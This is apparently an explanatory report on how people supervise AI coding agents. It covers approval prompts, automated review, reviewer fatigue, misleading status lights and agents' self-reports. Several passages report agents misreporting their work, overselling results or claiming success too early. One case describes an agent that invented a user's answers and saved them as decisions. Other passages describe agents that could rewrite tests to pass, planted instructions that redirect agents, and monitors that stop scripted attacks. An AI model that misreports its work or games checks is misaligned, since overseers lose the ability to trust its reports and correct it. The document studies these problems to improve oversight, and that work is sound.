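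Participants in one group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight necessary actions run and left the other ten for the participant to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants in a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

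| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan could not show that they saved time overall.

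The rules decided little in advance because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that took place when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked no necessary action. They could not have known this beforehand, so their choice was understandable.

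This group's high approval rate is harder to explain. The prompts described each action in the same words for everyone. People who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its prompts, so the people who answered them were more permissive. That cannot explain the whole difference, because the group approved 54% of all its unrequested actions through prompts, counting those that never led to a prompt, compared with 40% when people approved everything individually. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. Some participants also joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan recruited only for the rules condition, so the groups may have differed from the start.

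Some participants may also have approved an unrequested action because they found it helpful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of those prompted in each group approved. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so it was not possible to tell from their ratings which design blocked more actions.

### Automated review, plans and selective prompts

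The automated reviewer in Yan's experiment passed every unrequested action on to people, who still approved nearly half of them. A reviewer that can refuse actions itself avoids this problem. Hossain and colleagues let the monitor behind their ledger refuse actions during a set of scripted attacks. The number of harmful actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. When the monitor had incomplete records of the agents' actions, it obstructed their work much more, and they completed only 77% of harmless tasks.

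Automated review also gives users less control. Codex's review by a second model is off by default, but Michael and Roesner found that turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. Wang and colleagues point out that a reviewing model may also be vulnerable to the same planted instructions as the agent. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a model decides on approvals, and a separate mode that skips permission checks altogether, but a developer tired of prompts may see the two as equally convenient.

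Approving a plan would replace many small decisions with one larger one. The developer could approve a plan to reproduce the failing test, rebuild the test database and rerun the tests. This would make it easier to judge whether the work fits the task, but the plan might not name the database or the command. The invoice agent could have had an acceptable plan before it read the supplier's note. A plan therefore protects the developer only if something checks later actions against it. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested plan approval, so their results do not show whether it would catch more harmful actions than separate prompts.

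Another option is to ask only about risky actions, which requires someone to decide what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 coding actions as three different reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 safe, while the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but a developer and a tool's designer could easily draw the line in different places.

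Zhong and colleagues propose interrupting the user only for actions that can't be undone. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. During the work, it asks only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

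This moves much of the checking to the end, where it may be no easier. More than half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found large changes or changes to many files difficult to review. A developer reviewing 60 changed files may accept them all as quickly as they once approved 60 prompts, though they would at least see the actual changes.

### When more prompts could make an agent less safe

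If reviewers tire, each unnecessary prompt can make them less likely to catch a harmful action later. Turan modelled this by assuming that a reviewer judges a certain number of requests perfectly, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability at request n = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity)]

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would catch half of the risky actions around the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan combined this falling catch rate with a language model's risk scores for the 125 coding actions and varied how many actions went to the reviewer.

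| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Risky actions that got through at that share | Risky actions that got through if all were sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, more risky actions got through when the tool sent every action to the reviewer than when it sent about two-thirds, because a reviewer with too many actions to check got tired and approved risky ones. Risky actions also got through when the tool sent few actions, since it ran the rest without review.

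Whether an extra permission request is worth sending depends on how many risky actions are still to come. For example, if one extra request lowers a tired reviewer's chance of catching each later risky action by two percentage points, and ten risky actions are still to come, the reviewer will catch 0.2 fewer of them on average. When the reviewer is catching 80% of risky actions, the request is worth sending only if the action has more than a 25% chance of being risky (0.2 / 0.8). If only one risky action is still to come, the threshold falls to 2.5%.

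Turan did not test the model on people. The result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, but real reviewers may make mistakes when fresh, tire more slowly or recover after a break. By Turan's own labels, about two-thirds of the 125 actions were risky, far more than most developers are likely to see. The two experiments with people were too short to show whether reviewers tire this way. Participants answered 12 prompts in one and at most 18 in the other, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would not have begun to tire.

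## Green lights, passing checks and other signs that all is well

A developer's dashboard shows a green "completed" beside an agent's code review. The label is accurate, because the agent finished its turn without an error, but it doesn't show whether the review is sound, which is what the developer wants to know. The developer could easily take "completed" to mean "done properly" and merge the pull request.

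A positive indicator like this one reports that a single condition holds, and people infer that everything they care about is in order. They can make this mistake even when the indicator works perfectly. (Indicators that measure the wrong quantity in the first place are a separate problem.)

It is sometimes reasonable to take a green light as a sign that all is well. Suppose one in ten of an agent's changes has a defect, a ten-minute review always finds it, and an unnoticed defect wastes two hours. Skipping the review then loses 12 minutes on average, so the developer should review. If green means that the change passed tests that catch 80% of defects and never reject correct work, only about 2% of green changes are defective (0.02 / 0.92). Skipping the review now loses less than three minutes on average, so the developer can sensibly merge without one. A green light that means only that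 the agent has stopped may look the same on the screen, but the chance of a defect is still 10%, and the developer should still review.

### The browser padlock

For decades, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a site that used HTTPS. This protocol encrypts traffic between the browser and the site, and verifies that the browser has reached the address shown. It does not verify that the people who run the site are honest. A fraudster could register an address that resembled a bank's and set up HTTPS there, and the browser would correctly show the padlock.

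Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States what the padlock icon meant (*It builds trust with the customers*, 2022). Only 11% chose connection security alone. Another 59% chose it along with other meanings, such as that it was safe to enter data, and the remaining 30% chose only other meanings. People may not realise that they have misread the symbol. In a separate survey reported by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, 63% of 463 respondents thought they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning.

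The Google survey also tested how the padlock affected people's decisions. Each respondent saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral "tune" icon that looks like a pair of sliders, or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with the tune icon and 50% with no icon. Among people who saw the padlock, those who mentioned it when explaining their judgement were more willing to continue than those who did not (89% against 63%).

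These answers were about an imaginary purchase, and people may pay more attention to a padlock when a survey asks them about security. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which every participant entered a banking password even after the experimenters had removed the padlock. In another experiment they cite, more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on fake sites when HTTPS indicators were present.

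The padlock had also become much less informative. According to TechSpot, only 14% of the top million sites used HTTPS in 2013, but by 2023 it protected over 95% of the pages that people loaded in Chrome on Windows. The security company PhishLabs found in early 2021 that 82.7% of phishing attacks also used the certificates HTTPS depends on, according to slides by von Zezschwitz and colleagues. If 95% of honest pages and 83% of phishing pages show a padlock, seeing one lowers a 1% chance of phishing only to about 0.9%. This estimate is rough because the two percentages count different things in different years, but it suggests that the padlock was nearly useless for spotting a fake.

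Google redesigned Chrome's padlock icon in 2016 because many users misunderstood it. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (May 2023) announced that Chrome would drop the symbol, and version 117 replaced it with the tune icon later that year. TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* quotes Google as calling the misunderstanding "not harmless", because nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS. The FBI had already advised people in 2019 not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. Chrome still warns users when a connection is not secure.

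### Lights that invite pedestrians to cross

An automated car may have no driver to wave a pedestrian across, so designers have proposed exterior lights and symbols. Two virtual reality experiments tested what people do when such a signal is wrong.

In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people walked up to a road as a car approached with a screen on its front. A green figure meant that the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would not. In all 207 trials with a correct display, people did what it indicated. For nine participants, the display was wrong on the ninth of their twelve trials. Some of them saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, and said they waited because of the hand. The others saw a green figure on a car that kept going, and they waited too. Trust in the display fell sharply in the faulty trial and recovered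 in the next one.

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) got a more worrying result. Their car had a band of pulsing white light meant to show that it was giving way. In the first 36 trials of the main experiment, the light came on 18 times, and the car gave way each time. On the 37th trial, the light came on but the car drove past at 30 miles an hour, and 19 of the 53 participants in the analysis were on the road at that moment. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had excluded seven others who repeatedly walked in front of cars that showed no light.

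The two results are compatible. Only four or five of Holländer's participants saw a false green figure. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in the larger experiment, there was an 11% to 17% chance that none would.

The experimenters had told participants that the light meant the car was yielding, so those who stepped out believed them. In real traffic, a working light could mislead people in the same way. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might light up because it is yielding to another pedestrian or stopping for something further along the road. The light would be accurate, but a pedestrian who assumed the car was yielding to them could still walk into its path.

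When the light was correct, people crossed sooner and felt less at risk than when a car stopped with no light.

### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of this problem with an AI agent. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom judged an agent's work mainly by whether the visible result seemed to work. They then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three.

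In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution and two defective ones. The correct solution and one of the defective ones passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers call the flaw in that defective solution a silent defect. The other defective solution failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent, but they could not move on until the code passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

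In one task, for example, the code had to calculate members' totals from their charges and refunds, but the silently defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed.

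| Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped members who attended a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Kept the first waiting-list request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated tags as different if only their capitals differed | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
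| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of people who resolved a defect ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Confidence varied much less, and averaged 4.08 for the defect that only one person in 12 resolved. This suggests that an operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether work needs to be checked again.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did not rely on the passing checks alone to evaluate the code, but in 23 of these the extra work was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants examined a risk connected with the requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They resolved two more defects without a targeted test. The largest drop in cases came when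 participants chose what to check. One participant ran the test cases and the checks, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A tool that uses clicks and keystrokes to measure careful review could therefore classify more careful reviewers as idle. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

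It is unclear how many defects people missed because the checks passed. Every silent defect came with a pass, and no group worked without checks, so people might have missed just as many without them. A pass was also an unusually poor sign of correctness in this study, because about half of the solutions that passed at first were defective. Developers who can expect most passing code to be correct have more reason to trust a pass than these participants did. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

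### After a visible failure

A failed check might make people examine the next result more closely. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly restored people's scrutiny, which faded after a single success, but they do not consider the evidence conclusive.

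The second figure comes from only six people. The tasks also differed between the two groups, with some much harder than others, but the difference in results remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for this.

Fading scrutiny does not fully explain the numbers either. Participants resolved about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their extra care had worn off, the rate after a correct task should have returned to that level, but it dropped to 9%. A success after a failure may make people less careful than they were at the start, or these six people and their tasks may have been unusual.

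Pedestrians stayed wary for longer. After the first false light, they completed 12 more trials, in six of which the light came on correctly, and then met a second false light. None of the 28 people whose light normally came on before the car braked were on the road this time, compared with five of the 25 whose light normally came on after braking had begun. People were still cautious even though their trust ratings had largely recovered by then. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that the group of 28 had learned to wait and see whether the car slowed down. Waiting to see this takes a moment and could save a life, whereas finding an untested rule in working code can take several minutes.

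Seeing the results of earlier work may have a more lasting effect than one failed check. Between rounds, the programmers learned how their first three solutions had done. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did not check more often, but their checks led them to the defect more often. Practice could also explain the improvement, and average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. A coding tool could give similar feedback by reporting which merged changes later needed repair, though collecting that information might take months.

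### Saying what was checked and what was not

Replacing "completed" with "12 tests passed" would show which condition holds, but it may still reassure people about conditions it doesn't cover. In the padlock survey, respondents then saw Chrome's page information, which stated that the connection was secure. This reassured people whether they had first seen the padlock, the tune icon or nothing, although a secure connection is no evidence that a shop is honest.

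A general caveat may not be enough either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had read that the checks were limited and still missed most of the silent defects. The study had no comparison group without the caveat, so the caveat may still have helped somewhat.

A label could be more useful if it named a particular gap, such as "12 tests passed; none included a refund". This would help people decide what to test, the stage at which most participants went wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools highlight untested requirements but have not tested the idea. Such a label would not help everyone, since participants in five cases produced evidence of the defect and failed to recognise it. In the PaperTrail study, people trusted the model less after seeing what it had left out but kept just as much of its draft.

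A list of gaps can only include requirements that somebody has identified. If the developer never mentioned refunds, a tool that compares the tests with the request will not flag the lack of refund tests. The developer may then take a short list as a sign that everything else is fine. But if every finished task comes with 30 untested possibilities, most of them harmless, the developer will probably stop reading them. One compromise is to show only the untested requirement whose failure would do the most damage, with the rest a click away.

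### Removing the green light

A coding tool could follow Chrome and replace the green "completed" with a grey "stopped" or "ready for review". This would avoid suggesting that the work is good, but the padlock survey shows that removing a familiar sign has drawbacks. The shop in the survey was legitimate, so people who gave up their order because the padlock was missing gained no protection. Removing the symbol also made further information harder to find. When asked where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, 50% of respondents chose the padlock and 40% the tune icon, but only 16% the empty space. The drop in orders might shrink as people got used to the change, since respondents had seen the padlock for years and were not told why it was missing.

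Chrome could remove the padlock partly because a browser can detect a connection without HTTPS and warn about it, so the absence of a warning is good evidence that the connection is encrypted. No coding tool can detect every defect, so the absence of a warning beside a code change is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. A developer might start relying on the lack of warnings instead of the green label and be no better off.

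Hiding passing checks altogether would also remove useful information. In the example at the start of this section, a pass from tests that caught 80% of defects made it reasonable to skip the review. Without that result, the developer would have to spend ten minutes reviewing every change or guess which ones to review.

Operators also need some sign that an agent is working, because a blank row can hide a failure, as an unlit lamp can on the dark flight deck. Grey text reading "last output 40 seconds ago" would show activity without implying approval.

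A tool could therefore report activity, completion and test results separately, instead of using one green label for all three:

| Condition | Possible label | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is active | "Last output 40 seconds ago" | Whether it is working on the right thing |
| The agent has stopped | "Stopped, ready for review" | Whether it did what the developer asked |
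| The checks passed | "12 tests passed; none included a refund" | Whether the untested parts are correct |

None of these studies compared separate labels with a single green one, so it is uncertain whether separate labels would lead developers to check the right work more often. Separate labels also take longer to read than a coloured dot, which matters little when a developer is watching one agent but more when they are watching ten.

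## Who or what produces the status report

Separate labels for activity, completion and test results help only if each one is connected to what it describes. "12 tests passed" could come from the program that ran the tests, or from a sentence the agent wrote about them. The two labels look identical on a dashboard, but the agent's can appear even if no test ran. Engineers learned to ask what an indicator is connected to long before AI agents existed, partly through accidents.

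### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The cooling system could no longer shed enough heat, so its pressure rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut down automatically, the pressure fell and the control system commanded the valve to close, but it stuck open.

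A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it, not the valve's position. The control system had cut that power to close the valve, but the valve stayed open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The other instruments were hard to interpret. None directly showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators judged by the water level in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve. That level was rising, so they concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, which should have suggested that steam was still passing through, but a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and the operators were used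 to high readings there. Water stopped escaping through the valve when they closed a backup valve in the same line, but about half of the core melted.

The light was one of several causes. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also criticised the operators' training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to base this indicator on the valve's actual position or on the flow in the pipe beyond it.

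A coding tool makes the same mistake if it shows "deployed" as soon as the agent issues the deployment command. The server may still reject the new version, which would make the label false. The tool could avoid this by checking which version the server is running.

### The missing "AOA DISAGREE" alert

Two vanes on the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the pilots' displays should show "AOA DISAGREE". Boeing intended this alert to be standard, but the software linked it to an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The alert therefore worked only for airlines that had bought the gauge, and most had not.

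Boeing's engineers discovered the fault in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company decided that the fault did not affect safety and could wait for a later software update. Boeing told the FAA about it only after Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. One of that aircraft's sensors read about 21 degrees too high, and an automatic system that relied on this sensor alone repeatedly pushed the nose down.

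The alert did not appear on flight 610 or on the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. Indonesian investigators listed its absence as a contributing factor in the crash. The earlier crew did not see the alert and so could not report it, which left mechanics without a clue that the sensor was faulty. A working alert might not have prevented the crash, and Boeing maintained that pilots did not need it to fly safely.

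An alert that can never appear has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, so its negative predictive value (NPV) is 1 − p, the share of all cases that have no problem, and its silence gives the operator no information. In the earlier example, 1% of an agent's actions were harmful, and when the low-threshold monitor was silent, the chance that an action was harmful fell to about 0.1%. With a disconnected monitor, the chance stays at 1%, but the developer sees the same empty screen. One way to tell a working monitor from a disconnected one is to give it a harmless test case that should trigger an alert and see whether it does.

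### Three sources for the word "completed"

Unlike a relief valve, an AI agent can describe its own status in words, and many tools show that description on the dashboard. Supervisors therefore often rely on evidence from the system they are supervising. Suppose the agent that was investigating the unreliable test reports "Completed: fixed the intermittent failure, all tests pass". The developer could check this report against two other sources.

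| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | That the agent claims to have finished, and what reasons or doubts it gives | That the tests ran or passed |
| A recorder of the agent's actions | Which commands ran, in what order, and what they returned | That these were the right commands, or that the fix works |
| An independent test of the result | That the code met certain conditions when tested | That it meets conditions nobody tested |

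The value of the agent's account depends on how often the agent reports its failures. Suppose one job in ten goes wrong, and the agent reports "completed" after every good job and after eight in ten of the bad ones. About 8% of the jobs marked "completed" are then bad (0.08 / 0.98), so the developer learns very little from the label beyond the 10% failure rate. The account is still useful because it may be the only place where the agent explains why it chose one repair over another.

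A recorder's log can show that an agent's report is wrong. If the harness logs every command and the log contains no test run, the agent has no basis for claiming that all tests pass. Hossain and colleagues built their ledger's statements from recorded events and did not use the agent's own account. But a recorder captures only actions that pass through it. It may show that a script ran without showing everything the script did, and a command can finish without an error after doing nothing useful. If the agent can edit the log, the log is no longer independent evidence of what the agent did.

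An independent test gives the developer the most direct evidence of whether the agent fixed the problem, but a single passing run can be too weak. If the unreliable test originally failed in one run out of five, it would pass a single run 80% of the time even if the agent had fixed nothing. It would pass twenty runs in a row only about 1% of the time. The test must also be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can rewrite a test can make it pass without repairing the code.

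Even good tests can miss problems. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, gave real software issues to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). On average, 38% of the agent's solutions passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. When METR reviewed some of the agent's submissions by hand, none was ready to merge without changes. Newer models may do better, but a project can still have good reasons to refuse code that passes its tests. People also tend to read too much into a pass, as the experiment with silent defects suggested.

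### How accurately agents describe their work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns that led the developer to object or correct the agent. They found 16,118, and in 22.58% of these the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Some agents said an upload, test or deployment had succeeded when the next exchange showed it had not. In more than a quarter of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not.

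The 22.58% is a share of the breakdowns, not of all sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, although one session could contain several. The true number of false reports is probably higher, because the search could find only those that developers noticed and mentioned.

Two experts checked 200 of the episodes the model identified and judged 93% of them genuine. In a separate sample, the model's labels for the type of breakdown matched the experts' 84% of the time. The sessions came from developers who published their logs, so they may not represent private company work.

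Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became less frequent, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and claims of completion more than accurate reports, which are harder to measure. The rise could also reflect the growing use of command-line tools, where misreporting accounted for 27% of breakdowns, compared with 20% in code editors. Within each kind of tool, the rise was not statistically significant.

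*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) used a stricter standard. It counted an agent as overselling when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session's record supported. The agent also had to have access to the accurate information, so unavoidable mistakes did not count. A language model judged the sessions, and a second model challenged every case the first had called severe. Severe cases were either blatant or had serious consequences, such as a false report that hid data loss.

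In SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, 1.8% of the sessions contained severe overselling. At that rate, a developer who ran 20 sessions a day would encounter one such session about every three days.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply all 16 times. The agent invented choices, attributed them to the user, and saved them in a file of decisions. A recorder would have exposed this, because the log contained no answers.

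A milder case was much harder to judge. An agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. The agent had written the link into the code and the deployment had succeeded, so it could reasonably infer that the link worked, but it had not checked.

By contrast, Transluce gives an example of accurate reporting in which another agent reported that 256 tests had passed and the test output showed the same number. A tool could make such reports more likely by copying the number from the output, so that the agent does not have to restate it.

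The 1.8% and the 22.58% do not conflict, because Transluce counted severe cases among all sessions, while Tang and colleagues counted false reports of any severity among breakdowns. The studies are not fully independent, since 5,785 of the larger study's sessions came from SWE-chat.

Both figures could understate the problem. Transluce found misleading omissions harder to detect than false statements, because showing that an agent left something out can require checking the whole session. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who reports overselling says the problem is probably more common and more visible in their own work than elsewhere, since that work often involves long autonomous runs on hard-to-check tasks. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that agents' accounts may be least reliable on the tasks where operators most depend on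 them.

### How rarely agents ask

A dashboard shows "needs input" only if the agent stops to ask for it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens. The collection now holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, whose developers agreed to the logging. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Users interrupted it or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts.

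The absence of a question is therefore weak evidence that the agent has understood the request. Suppose the agent asks a question in three of 100 turns, and the user interrupts or objects in 50. If all three questions came in turns with an interruption or objection, 47 of the other 97 turns (48%) would also have one. If none did, the share would be 50 of 97 (52%). Both shares are close to the 50% rate for all turns, so the developer can learn almost nothing from the lack of a question about whether they will have to correct the work.

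Three questions in 100 turns is too few for developers to treat "needs input" as a reliable warning of confusion. The rate is also much lower than in an earlier analysis by Anthropic, a difference that Baumann and colleagues found surprising. This does not mean that agents should ask before half of their turns. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so reading an unnecessary question could take longer than correcting a small mistake, and some objections concern faults the agent could not have prevented by asking.

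They add that agents rarely signal uncertainty, but their figures for this count requests for clarification. An agent can also express doubt without asking anything, for example by writing "I could not reproduce the failure" in its final summary. The 3% figure does not show how often agents include such warnings, or whether the warnings appear in the right places.

### Rules against invented progress

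The Signal Rail's ban on showing progress that has not happened also applies to the row's text and other patterns. A percentage appears only when the tool doing the work reports real progress. Otherwise, the row shows the word "ACTIVE" or a pair of dashes. The listening display stays still when the microphone picks up nothing.

If a tool reports 52% and then 50%, the rail stays at 52% to avoid flickering, so it can briefly overstate progress. It moves back only after a reset, a change of task or the start of a new phase with its own label.

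Grella argues that users learn to distrust an interface's other signals when it displays invented progress. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The rules govern only what the display adds, so if a tool wrongly reports that it is 80% finished, the rail will show 80%.

### Heartbeats and stale labels

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' status messages. The October draft is version 0.1, and no standards body has reviewed or endorsed it. Each agent sends short messages to a status server, which passes the agent's current state on to dashboards. A crashed agent cannot report its own crash, so the server also has to infer an agent's state from missing messages.

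The server tracks whether an agent is still in contact through heartbeats, which are messages the agent sends at regular intervals. Each agent declares its own interval, between 1 second and 5 minutes. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable". An agent with a 10-second interval would get this label after 25 seconds of silence. The extra time allows for one lost message and some delay.

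The server should keep the last known task on the screen but mark it as stale. A developer who sees "working (stale)" knows that the agent was working when it last made contact and that its current state is unknown. An ordinary "running" label that stays up after a crash hides this uncertainty.

The protocol also separates conditions that one label might combine. Lifecycle describes whether an agent is, for example, idle, busy or shutting down. Health describes whether it can work properly, and each task has a state of its own. An agent can therefore be busy, short of a service it needs and still working on a bug fix, all at once. (Two further categories cover turn-taking in conversations and restrictions placed on an agent.)

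An agent can keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped doing useful work, so it can optionally also send a counter that rises whenever it completes a step, such as a call to a model or a tool. If the counter doesn't rise for too long during active work, the server changes the agent's health to "stalled". Tasks waiting for a person's approval do not trigger this label. The right time limit depends on the work, because generating an image can take much longer than writing a paragraph.

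### A stalled agent and a false "completed"

The rail is a display and the protocol is a way to send states, so a tool could use both. Going by their specifications, they would treat common failures as follows:

| What has happened | Signal Rail | Agent Status Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has lost contact | Depends on whether the program drawing the rail detects the failure | "Unreachable", with the last task marked stale |
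| A call to the model has hung, but heartbeats continue | "Thinking" keeps moving | "Busy" and "healthy", then "stalled" if the server checks progress |
| The agent keeps repeating a command that fails | Shows whatever state the agent reports | The counter can keep rising, so "stalled" may never appear |
| The agent wrongly reports that it has finished | One sweep to the right, then a full row marked "DONE" | Task "completed" |

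The rail's "thinking" pattern runs on a clock, whether or not any work is being completed. If the model never answers but the display program keeps running, the pattern will keep crossing the row until something changes the state. A developer who sees the movement could easily assume that work is advancing, although the pattern indicates only that the agent is thinking and so doesn't break the rule against invented progress. The time shown beside the pattern may be the only clue that something is wrong, and it helps only if the developer knows how long the step normally takes.

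If the server uses the optional counter, the protocol handles a hung call better than an agent that runs the same failing command 50 times, because each failed attempt can count as a completed step. A limit on the task's total time would eventually catch the repetition, but that is optional too. The agent also supplies the counter, so a faulty agent could increase it without doing anything useful.

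Neither design can detect a false "completed" by itself. The protocol defines "completed" as "finished successfully", but the server does not test the result. When the server receives records from an existing monitoring system, it can label an agent's run "completed" just because the run ended without an error. This repeats the Three Mile Island mistake by treating the end of the run as a successful result.

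The protocol lets other programs report on an agent. If they disagree with the agent about its health, the dashboard can show both reports, and a safety monitor can place the agent under review even if the agent reports no problems. But the rules for disagreements do not cover the state of a task. "Completed" is also final, so a test that fails an hour later cannot reopen the same task. The server should eventually remove finished tasks from the live view, including any wrongly marked "completed".

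A dashboard could reduce the problem by naming the source of each status. The protocol already has a field for each message's sender, so the label could read "agent reports completed; result not tested". The independent test could run as a second task with its own state. For the unreliable test, the developer would see "agent reports fixed" beside "passed 20 of 20 runs". The second result would come directly from the program that ran the test.

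## Dashboards for supervising several agents

A developer with four agents cannot read everything they write. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that one request to a coding agent produces about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Reading that takes about 13 minutes at an average speed of 238 words a minute. If four agents each finished a request every 20 minutes, the developer would have about 54 minutes of reading in that time.

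Developers watch for signs that an agent needs them. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who often ran several agents at once. Ten of them arranged their screens to see every active session at a glance, and the other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both groups missed updates when they turned away, most often errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response.

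### Where operators look

The SEEV model predicts how people divide their visual attention among displays. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his co-workers built it from four factors, which *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) defines roughly as follows:

- Salience is how likely a display is to attract attention, for example through colour or movement.
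- Effort is the work of moving attention to it.
- Expectancy is how often it shows something new.
- Value is the cost of missing what it shows.

According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), the model predicts the percentage of time that people spend looking at each area. In its additive form, each area gets a score:

score = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

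The weights s, ef, ex and v set how much each factor counts. Dividing each area's score by the total gives a rough estimate of where someone will look. Another version of the model, which describes where people should look, leaves out salience and is based mainly on how often information arrives and how much the task matters.

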